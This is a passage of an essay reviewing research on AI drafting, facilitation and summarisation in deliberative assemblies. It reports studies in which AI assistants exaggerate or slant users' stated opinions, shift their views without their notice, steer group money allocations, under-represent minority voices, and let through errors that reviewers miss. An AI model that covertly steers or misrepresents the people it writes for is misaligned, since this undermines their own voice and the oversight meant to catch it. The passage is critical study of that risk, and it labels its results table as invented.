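The most important difference is that a member's colleagues may object. Suppose a draft misreports something all forty residents said, and each has a 9% chance of objecting, the rate in Wu's experiment. If they act independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will object, though the chance is lower if they tend to overlook the same things. In an assembly, that person can speak up and the others can look again, though social pressure may keep the objector quiet. If the residents deal only with an AI mediator, about four of them will probably object, each alone, and the other 36 may approve the text, giving it 90% support, enough to pass even an 85% threshold.

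## What people change when they approve an AI draft of their own view

Researchers hide the change in choice blindness experiments, whereas someone using an AI writing assistant can see its changes to her words and undo them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much people use this option in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

The main study, in the summer of 2025, had 1,501 writers, all adults in the UK. Each gave her opinion on three political propositions, such as that Covid vaccination should be compulsory for everyone eligible. She rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from her rating, her reasons or her full paragraph. She had to edit the AI paragraph until she felt it reflected her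 opinion. Finally, she said which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone, or that she liked them equally.

Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. They had already written their own, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save work. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

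### What readers made of the approved texts

People have good reason to leave an accurate draft alone, so edit rates can't show whether anything went wrong. Röttger and colleagues therefore had 10,017 other people rate the paragraphs and guess what the writers were like, without telling them that AI was involved. The main comparison excluded AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own. The first column below shows how AI help changed readers' ratings, and the second shows how acceptable writers said they would find such a change, both on scales from 0 to 100.

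| With AI help, writers or their texts seemed... | Change in readers' ratings | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinions | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also judged the writers to be more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6), less angry (−3.7), better educated and richer. The three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways. The changes were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph as when it had only her rating or her reasons.

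When Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, they found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate. This makes it hard to treat the AI's changes as mere corrections, although people don't describe themselves perfectly. In some cases the AI version might still be closer to what the writer thinks, such as when someone with firm views writes a hesitant paragraph and the AI makes it firmer.

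A writer may reasonably prefer a clearer text even if it is somewhat less accurate. With AI help, writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained less than three. This could be fairer in a process that tends to reward articulate people, but it also makes people sound alike. A council reading forty such opinions would find it harder to tell a resident who is certain from one who is undecided.

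The changes affected how readers treated the writers. In a follow-up, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who they were told could return some of a larger sum. They entrusted 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49p for the paragraphs where AI had most changed readers' impressions and 0.58p where it had changed them least. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive than human ones, but only where AI had changed impressions a lot. This may be partly because AI changed weak paragraphs the most, and those are easier to make more persuasive.

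### Approving changes they objected to

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet they approved texts that, on average, did this. This is less of a contradiction for any one person, because writers were giving their opinion of such changes in general, and someone who objected may have approved a paragraph that left her own position unchanged. The 4.5-point shift is also an average over thousands of paragraphs, and a careful writer could easily miss a shift of that size in a single text.

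This is a problem for ratification because these writers were much better placed to check a draft than members of a group are. The text spoke only for them, and they checked it minutes after writing down what they thought. They could change any word, whereas members of the French climate convention had to find 19 supporters. They could also choose their own paragraph instead, an option that protects people well in the agenda-setting model. But the model assumes that people can tell where a text lies on the line, and these writers apparently could not, or did not mind.

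A change too small for one writer to notice can still matter if it happens to everyone. Suppose 20 of the council's 40 residents mildly favour giving 16-year-olds the vote, scoring 60 on a support scale from 0 to 100, and the other 20 are mildly against, scoring 40. If AI help moves each resident's stated view five points further from the middle, the two groups appear to be at 65 and 35. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 30, although the average is still 50. Even though every resident had approved her own text, a mediator looking for common ground would start from a group that seems 50% more divided than it is.

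If the council kept only the approved versions, residents would also lose the record of their original views, which they need to check a group draft.

### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing that AI could do this would change what writers did. Most of the 669 new writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. Some warnings said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and some said both. None of them reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred.

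Fewer than 200 people saw each version of the warning, so the study could have missed a small effect. The warnings were also general, describing what AI tends to do but not whether or where it had done so in the paragraph the writer was reading. So the result counts against the idea that knowing about the risk is enough. It doesn't show whether writers couldn't find the changes or found them and thought the clearer prose was worth it.

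The next study, with 769 writers, tested whether the drafts could be fixed instead. The models now worked only from writers' lists of reasons, because this had produced the largest shift towards extremity. The shift was 7.4 points without correction and 6.2 points with an instruction that explained the problem and asked the model not to distort the writer's position, a difference that could be due to chance.

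Choosing among several drafts worked better. The team trained one reward model to predict where readers would place an AI paragraph on the issue, from 0 to 100, and another to predict from a writer's reasons where they would place the paragraph she wrote herself. The AI wrote a batch of candidates, and the system calculated for each one:

excess extremity = |candidate's position − 50| − |writer's position − 50|

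It then picked the candidate with the smallest excess or shortfall, after multiplying any excess by 0.688 and any shortfall by 0.448, because more writers had objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. Suppose a writer's own paragraph would be at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 78 is eight points too extreme and scores 5.5. A candidate at 60 is ten points too moderate but scores only 4.5, so it wins. (The formula measures only distance from the middle, so a candidate at 30, arguing the opposite case just as strongly, would score a perfect zero. A model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to produce one.)

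The correction more than halved the shift, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9% without the correction. The chosen paragraphs also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the uncorrected ones did, which probably explains the drop. Readers tend to see these qualities and extremity together, so it is hard to remove the extremity and keep the rest.

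A convener who chose between the two systems by how often people approved their drafts would pick the one that distorted people's positions more. The Habermas Machine's training for endorsement raised the same worry, but the evidence that approval doesn't always track accuracy came from other tasks, such as programming. Here the drafts stated people's own political opinions. Extremity is only one kind of distortion, though, and a drafter that merges many opinions may well produce statements that are too bland instead.

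### Writers who felt in control

People may accept an AI draft more readily because they know they can change it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever the writers paused, an AI assistant set up to favour one side had suggested text. In each interview, the researchers replayed the session and asked what the writer had been thinking.

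Writers said they read each suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another noticed that he had moved away from his neutral position and did not mind. "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," he said. A third said the AI had not influenced him, because he had turned down some of its suggestions.

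The right to edit protected these writers from sentences they disagreed with, but it protected their choice of subjects much less, because they could judge only the ideas they saw. Even a writer who refused a suggestion could end up staying on its subject, as when one participant stopped to argue against the assistant's points. A few people resisted throughout, including a trained writer who typed fast to keep the assistant from interrupting.

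Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The typical writer with an assistant took 28 words of a 112-word text from it. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in their text were almost four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis counted only words that people had typed themselves.

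These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the assistants is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistant was an old model, GPT-3, that was deliberately slanted and interrupted writers often, so a neutral tool would presumably have a weaker effect.

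### Whether biased assistants change minds

Jakesch and colleagues found that their assistant affected people's opinions as well as their texts. In a survey after the writing task, people who had used it had shifted towards its side. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found the same effect on other topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how these experiments worked.

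In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, another read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and a third had no help. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the difference. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text, which is surprising because people who opposed testing had the most reason to refuse it.

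In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so that they could track changes of mind directly. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, fracking and genetically modified organisms. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

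Nobody knows yet how long such shifts in opinion last, and the researchers slanted these assistants on purpose. But the result should still worry a convener who offers residents help with writing their opinions. A resident whose opinion has shifted will later check the group statement against her new opinion, so a draft with the same slant as the assistant would seem to represent her view accurately.

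As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had done that too, and most still chose the AI paragraph. Writing first may keep an opinion from shifting, and it leaves a record, but it evidently doesn't ensure that people submit what they wrote.

A slanted assistant can also change decisions. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people assessed a male and a female candidate for a financial analyst job. When the assistant suggested stereotypically male traits for the woman, such as "analytical", participants rated her as more competent, chose her as the leader and offered her a higher salary, but they were also less willing to work with her. These effects are steering, even though many people would welcome most of them.

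### Errors that doctors let through

Researchers can count how many plain mistakes a reviewer catches in a reply to a patient, whereas nobody can say for certain what a faithful paragraph about the death penalty would have been. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a simulation in which Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages to review and edit. Four of the replies contained errors that the researchers knew about.

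The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors: a mistyped medicine name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the danger to the child. Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

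Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the reply and left the error in. So a convener can't take edits as proof that members have checked a text thoroughly, because someone might improve the tone of a paragraph and still overlook an error in it.

These doctors knew far more about medicine than most assembly members know about their subject. But they were answering made-up messages, and an assembly member checking a draft of her own opinion has the advantage of knowing what she thinks. Most of the 18 drafts were fine, which probably made the doctors less watchful. An AI mediator that usually represents people well could make them less watchful too.

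Doctors are more selective in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several trials in which staff could use an AI draft or write their own reply. In three of them, staff used only about 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of the three, they used just 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits. This is good evidence that people don't accept whatever a model writes when the stakes are real and they can easily do without it. It doesn't show how many errors remained in the drafts they used.

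Reviewers may also be better at removing invented claims than the simulation suggests. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but these may have mattered less, because doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same item more than half the time. In another test that Biro and Ratwani describe, of AI tools that take notes during appointments, omissions were the most common error. They warn that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content.

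## Measured steering by AI facilitators and summarisers

To find out whether someone steered a group towards an outcome, researchers have to compare where the group ended up with where similar groups ended up under a different facilitator or none. Asking participants whether they approve of the outcome does not show whether they were steered.

### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made this comparison with real money. In November 2025, 846 people in groups of three divided a donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Some took part twice, so they filled 879 places across two studies. In each of three rounds, each group member privately chose how to split money among three charities, discussed it with the others for five minutes by text chat, and privately chose again. The average of the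 three final splits became the group's decision, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more say over the $7,200.

The first study compared AI models. The second, with 675 participants, is more informative about steering because every group had one round without a facilitator. In the other two rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted either as a summariser or as a "principles-based" facilitator, which watched for problems such as hasty agreement and often responded with a question. The summariser was instructed not to suggest splits, and the principles-based facilitator was instructed not to lead or persuade.

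| | No facilitator | Summariser | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus during the round (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Change in the Global Fund for Women's share, in percentage points | n/a | −3.8 | −5.5 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

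The facilitators made no significant difference to consensus, perhaps because the groups hardly needed help. Even without a facilitator, the median group ended in complete agreement. Participants still clearly preferred having a facilitator.

The allocations did change, though. An equal split gives each charity a third of the budget, so a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they chose the sample size to detect changes in consensus. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is strong enough to survive a correction for this (p < 0.001), but the test may overstate the certainty if it treated three people who had just talked to each other as independent.

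The transcripts suggest that facilitators repeated the splits members proposed, including unusual ones, and that members then anchored on them. Members also had a reason to settle on the most visible split, since agreement gave their group more influence. But repetition may not be the whole explanation, because one would expect it from a summariser, yet the larger shift came with the facilitator that mostly asked questions.

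Nobody drafted or ratified a group text in this experiment. In one respect participants had more control than ratification would have given, because each could set her own final split freely. The shift still occurred, and their satisfaction ratings did not reflect it. Members voting privately can reject a text that departs from what they want, but such a vote is a poor check on a discussion that has already changed their preferences.

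Parisi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of inclusion". Participants who preferred a facilitator often wrote that it had made sure everyone was heard, but participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one. The phrase overstates the evidence, because people did not rate themselves as more heard in the facilitated rounds. Counting messages is also a crude way to measure inclusion. A quiet member may have more influence if the facilitator repeats her one remark to the others, even if she writes no more than before.

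### A facilitator that improved decisions

A facilitator's influence can also be good for a group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew some facts about the candidates, and each member had a few more that the others didn't. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so members could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew.

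The AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came quickly. It could not see the candidates' ratings and did not know the right answer. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. Some of this gain may come from greater agreement instead of better judgment, since facilitated groups were also much more likely to reach a unanimous choice overall. An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), found that an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not solve their difficulty in combining it.

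Córdova and colleagues contrast their design with having groups approve AI-drafted statements, because their facilitator helped with the discussion and left the decision to the members. The difference is real, but the facilitators in the charity experiment had much the same role. The researchers could also tell help from steering because the hiring task had a correct answer, whereas a council's question about the voting age has none.

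### How well summaries cover minority opinions

A summariser can steer a group by representing some members less well than others. All 18 models tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., October 2025) represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well. The meaning of this result depends on how the researchers scored representation.

They first had 4,500 people write an opinion on one of ten questions and then read an AI summary of other people's opinions on the same question. Each person rated how well the summary represented her own view, and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was. The team used most of these ratings to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, the judge predicts how the opinion's author would rate the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

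For the minority test, the team collected 1,000 new opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. It asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Each model then summarised all 1,000 opinions on a topic at once. The judge gave minority opinions lower scores for every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The team had rescaled the ratings, so 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale people had used.

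People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the team also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen sets of opinions showed almost no gap. The two methods picked out largely different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, for example saying that they needed more data before judging tariffs. The software flagged claims such as that tariffs help restart conversations about race.

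Some gap is reasonable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions cannot include every unusual one. A summary that leaves people out because they sound unsure is harder to defend. The judge's scores are also only predictions, and they agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.48). Nobody whose opinion went into a summary read it, so the study cannot show whether the minority would have voted against it.

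AI summaries can also treat participants unequally for reasons unrelated to how unusual their views are. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The summaries were also less faithful to speakers whose languages had less text available for training models, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations. The bias against mid-debate speakers may depend on the material, since Zhu and colleagues found that the order of opinions made no meaningful difference. A member of a multilingual assembly who saw only the summary could not tell whether her point was missing because few people shared it or because of the language she spoke.

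### Edits that lean one way

If members use AI to write their opinions, those opinions may be tilted before anyone summarises them. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made people's opinions seem more extreme. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help also pushes opinions towards one side.

Nine language models received human-written posts to improve, or arguments to turn into posts, on 13 contested topics such as abortion and gun control, with instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the AI's work. The main test used posts from both sides, so a model that just made every post firmer would have raised some scores and lowered others. Instead, nearly all the models shifted scores in one direction overall on nearly every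 topic. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic in the main test except atheism.

Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may come from a habit of making posts more positive rather than from a political preference. Such a habit could still steer a group, in a direction that depends partly on how the convener words the question. Residents' opinions would drift towards lowering the voting age if they were asked "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", but might drift towards keeping it if they were asked "Should we keep the voting age at 18?"

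The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, because a user would be unlikely to share them. No real users approved or rejected the edits, but the measured bias is what would remain if users rejected every reversal and accepted every smaller change. If an edit moves a resident's mildly favourable opinion from 0.6 to 0.75, the opinion is still favourable, and she has no obvious reason to object.

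A convener cannot find this kind of slant just by asking the model for its views. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. For example, they expressed favourable views of atheism, but their edits shifted text against it.

#### What the simulation adds

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate what such edits could do to a whole social network. In the model, each person gives some weight to her original opinion and otherwise moves towards what her contacts post, over and over again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is

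shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

where λ is the weight people give their original opinion and *m* is the share of an opinion that survives the AI's editing. Suppose opinions average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each one a tenth of the way towards 80. The one-off bias is 3 points. If λ is 0.3, the long-run shift is about 5.7 points, because people keep responding to posts that the AI has already tilted.

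In simulations with a real Twitter network and editing patterns estimated from Gemma 3, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody has measured such a shift in real users. It also depends on people repeatedly reading each other's edited posts, so it would have little chance to build up among forty residents who each submit one opinion to a mediator. The bias measured in the edits therefore matters more for ratification than the simulated shift.

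The team also found a slant in a feature already in use, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which has the Grok model add context to a post. The researchers ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When they removed the guideline to include insights "challenging mainstream narratives", one of four in the instructions, the bias was no longer significant. So one guideline in a mediator's instructions, which participants normally never see, can be enough to slant what the mediator writes.

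### AI agents as ordinary members

AI can shape a group's wording even when it hasn't been assigned to draft it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the AI agents were ordinary group members. Each group had 24 members, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In every round, both partners described the same abstract figure, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common description.

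Agreement was somewhat stronger with three agents in the group than among humans alone. It was weaker when a third or half of the members were agents. It was strong again when three-quarters were, but that group had largely settled on the agents' way of describing the figure. The group with three agents compared the figure to real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents listed shapes such as "triangle" and "square". The 18-agent group's descriptions scored lower for concreteness (2.72 against 2.99 on a five-point scale) and contained almost no comparisons to real objects.

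The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than humans did, so humans who wanted to match their partners had to make most of the changes. This required no persuasion, and something similar could happen on a site such as Habermolt, where the agents' opinions already tend to sound alike.

However, when Chen and colleagues asked the humans afterwards, those in the group with the most agents agreed less with their group's final description than the other participants did. This is more encouraging for ratification than the flat satisfaction ratings in the charity experiment. People may go along with wording while they are trying to coordinate but still report their doubts when asked separately. But that group had only six humans, so the finding needs repeating. They could also see the shape whose description they were rating, whereas residents judging a summary of forty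 opinions usually cannot see the originals.

### A known slant and different ratification rules

None of these studies tested whether ratification removes steering. The closest test used human moderators. In Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), 107 students on a Yale politics course chose their own writing and exam requirements, without knowing they were in an experiment. They discussed each choice in small groups and then voted by secret ballot, with a majority of the whole class deciding.

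Some moderators stayed neutral. Others, chosen at random, read three short scripted statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. In the neutral groups, 17% voted for the less popular writing option, which included a long final paper. Support for that option was about 20 points higher in groups whose moderator favoured it. In the exam vote, moderators who backed the less popular option reduced support for the more popular one by almost 20 points. The moderators influenced the votes even though the ballot was private and the students had a real stake in it.

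Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups a rule that gave everyone a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. The rule did not detectably weaken the moderators' influence, although with only 24 groups the test could easily have missed an effect.

The evidence that human facilitators sway people is mixed. In a nationwide experiment in Tanzania on how to use natural gas revenues, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators affected opinions. But *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe where, according to Spada and Vreeland, differences between discussion leaders explained over a third of the variation in outcomes.

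The Yale experiment varied the slant but used only one voting rule. *Deliberation and Polarization* had 216 participants divide real money between themselves and a refugee organisation, under either a unanimity rule or a rule that took the median choice, but nobody slanted the discussion. No published study appears to have randomly varied both an AI mediator's slant and the group's rule for ratifying its text.

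Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Groups would write their opinions on the voting age, and a mediator with secret instructions to favour one side would draft a statement. Half the mediators would lean towards lowering the age and half against. The researchers would randomly assign each group a ratification rule, then have judges who did not know the group's rule or its mediator's slant place the final text on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are some invented results:

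| Ratification rule | Final text, mediator in favour | Final text, mediator against | Gap | Slant removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 70 | 40 | 30 | n/a |
| Vote on the whole text | 68 | 41 | 27 | 10% |
| Vote on each paragraph | 63 | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Right to amend | 58 | 49 | 9 | 70% |

If no slant remained, the two columns would be the same. A position on a scale doesn't capture omissions, so the mediator should also leave out a specific point that at least two members had made. The researchers could then count how many groups under each rule put it back. They would also need some faithful drafts, because a rule under which groups reject everything would stop every slanted text but be useless. Reading a draft can change people's minds, so the researchers should compare the final text both with what members wrote at the start and with what they think at the end.

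Simulated voters could not replace the participants. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) tested a rule for selecting arguments on simulated voters and concluded that the rule inherits and amplifies whatever discernment the voters already have. The experiment would need to measure how discerning real members are. The decision should also matter to the participants, as it did to the Yale students. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith in an AI-mediated process with real political stakes.

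The experiment would need a manageable number of participants. If groups restore the missing point 20% of the time under one rule and 40% under another, about 80 groups per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With groups of five and the four rules in the table, that is about 1,600 people. Adding an equal number of groups that receive faithful drafts would bring the total to about 3,200, which is still fewer than took part in the Habermas Machine experiments.

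## Showing participants what a draft changed or left out

Members can ask to restore a missing point only if they know it is gone. At the convention on children's time, members could reject outside experts' changes because the organisers listed them for separate votes. But a list of edits only shows changes to an existing draft. To find out what the first draft left out, members need the material the drafter worked from, or another text made from it.

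### Sources for every sentence

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani of Northwestern University in Qatar sets out a detailed design for showing participants what a draft changed or left out. Software would split a group statement into short clauses and score how closely each clause resembles every contribution. It would then run a "knockout" test by removing the contributions that seem to lie behind a clause, generating the clause again and measuring how much it changes.

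The links would work in both directions. A resident who clicked on a clause would see the contributions that had probably led to it, with a confidence score. This should expose invented claims, because they would have no convincing source. She could also start from her own paragraph and see which clauses it had influenced. If it had influenced none, she would know that the draft had left out her contribution.

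The knockout test could mislead a participant, though. Suppose nine residents asked for better politics lessons and the draft includes them. If the software removes one resident's paragraph, the other eight still produce the clause, so each of the nine might be told that she had no influence. The software would have to remove all nine paragraphs together. It would also need to generate the clause several times, because a language model may change its wording even when the input stays the same. Similarity scores can mislead too, because a program may rate "Sixteen-year-olds are ready to vote" and "sixteen-year-olds are not ready to vote" as close when they differ by only one word.

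Zaghouani also proposes a score for how much a statement leaves out:

erasure = sum of [importance of each critique × (1 − its closest match in the statement)]

If the critique about politics lessons has an importance of 0.9 and its closest match in the draft is 0.5, it adds 0.45 to the score. A new sentence that matches the critique at 0.9 would cut this to 0.09. The score covers only critiques that somebody has flagged, so it will miss any others.

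Participants could challenge at least three clauses per round, and the system would offer two or three rewordings of each. In Zaghouani's invented example, 12 of 200 participants want better disability access to transport, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design" and leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a rewording, without needing a facilitator. That would repair the omission, but it would let one person choose words for all 200. The full group votes at the end, and its members could judge the change only if someone pointed it out.

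Zaghouani estimates that the computing would cost $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000, although facilitators' reviewing time would grow from half an hour to more than a day. The loss of privacy may be a greater drawback. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution could discourage people from speaking candidly, and in a group of forty, residents might well guess who wrote what. He also warns that a convener could display only the links that make the process look inclusive.

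He presents all this as a framework, with no results from a working system. His proposed test would need about 750 people and cost $11,000 to $15,000. It would include versions without the source links and without the challenges, to find out whether either is useful enough to justify the extra effort.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in AI answers about research papers to evidence. Its users liked the idea, but only a few found the tasks easy. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) reports a study in which 21 parents, staff and other members of a school community saw AI-assisted stories with citations to what the community had said. Researchers asked them how authentic and relevant the stories felt, but their answers don't show whether the citations helped anyone catch a mistake.

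A third tool, CoTrace, shows people which goals in a piece of joint work came from the AI. In a small user study reported in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), people revised their judgements after seeing CoTrace's analysis. They may have anchored on its scores, but their comments suggest that they also used its explanations. If so, people can lose track of what an AI contributed even to work they helped produce, and a record can help them notice it.

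### What happened to 488 suggestions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, started with everything people had said, whereas source links start with a finished text. They ran a three-day assembly in which 19 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made recommendations on campus sustainability. The students wrote the recommendations themselves, so the study gives some idea of how much a group leaves out when it does its own drafting.

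Everyone wore a microphone, and the recordings ran to more than 40 hours. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, extracted 488 explicit suggestions from the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16 of them, each with at least 80% support.

The researchers encoded the suggestions and recommendations by meaning, much as the Habermas Machine team had encoded opinions, and plotted them on a map. Large areas of the map held suggestions but no recommendations. The researchers then took the 100 suggestions furthest from any recommendation and sorted them by hand:

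| Suggestions | Number |
|---|---|
| Furthest from any recommendation | 100 |
| Of these, proposed a specific action | 54 |
| Of these, differed from every recommendation | 21 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 13 |

Fifteen of the 54 specific proposals were about food. Existing recommendations covered seven of these, and the other eight contained only three distinct ideas, including reusable tableware in the dining halls. Twelve proposals on renewable energy and emissions contained only one new idea.

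Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore read most of the gap as a sign of healthy deliberation, in which people raise many ideas, combine or improve some and discard others. Many of the 100 suggestions expressed priorities, such as putting short-term goals first, that could not have become policies on their own. The 13 missed ideas came from 11 different students, so the group had not just ignored one person. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the omissions either, because students raised four of the 13 on the last day. The researchers could not determine why these ideas disappeared, but they suggest that students may have been tired or reluctant to write another recommendation about food.

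This reading is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' view of which ideas were viable. The students could have said whether they had dropped the 13 on purpose. The researchers also left the other 388 suggestions unsorted, and some may have differed from a recommendation in an important detail. For example, a suggestion to let 16-year-olds vote in local elections would be very close on the map to a recommendation to let them vote in all elections. Distance on the map is therefore more useful for finding missing subjects than altered claims.

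The transcripts also showed why one proposal failed. A call for MIT to divest its endowment from fossil fuels passed a preliminary vote on the second day. On the third, an expert told a student who supported it that fossil fuels made up a tiny part of the endowment. The student moved from "agree" to "neutral", which had the same effect as voting against. Six others also withdrew their support, and the proposal fell below 80%. Three of the six said they had changed their minds, and three said that the assembly's central question had affected how they voted.

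Officials who saw only the final list would not have known that divestment had nearly made it. With the trace, they could ask whether the expert had given good advice or steered the students, and whether a different question would have saved the proposal. Ratification votes do not record the influence of the expert or the question.

The method requires recording every conversation, and the researchers could not publish the full transcripts without compromising the students' privacy. They did the analysis after the assembly ended, but suggest a live version that would remind members of neglected ideas while they draft. An AI-mediated process could do this more easily, because its participants already write their contributions down. The council could give its forty residents a list of every suggestion, with the number of people who made it, and ask which omitted ones the draft should have included.

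### Two drafts of the same opinions

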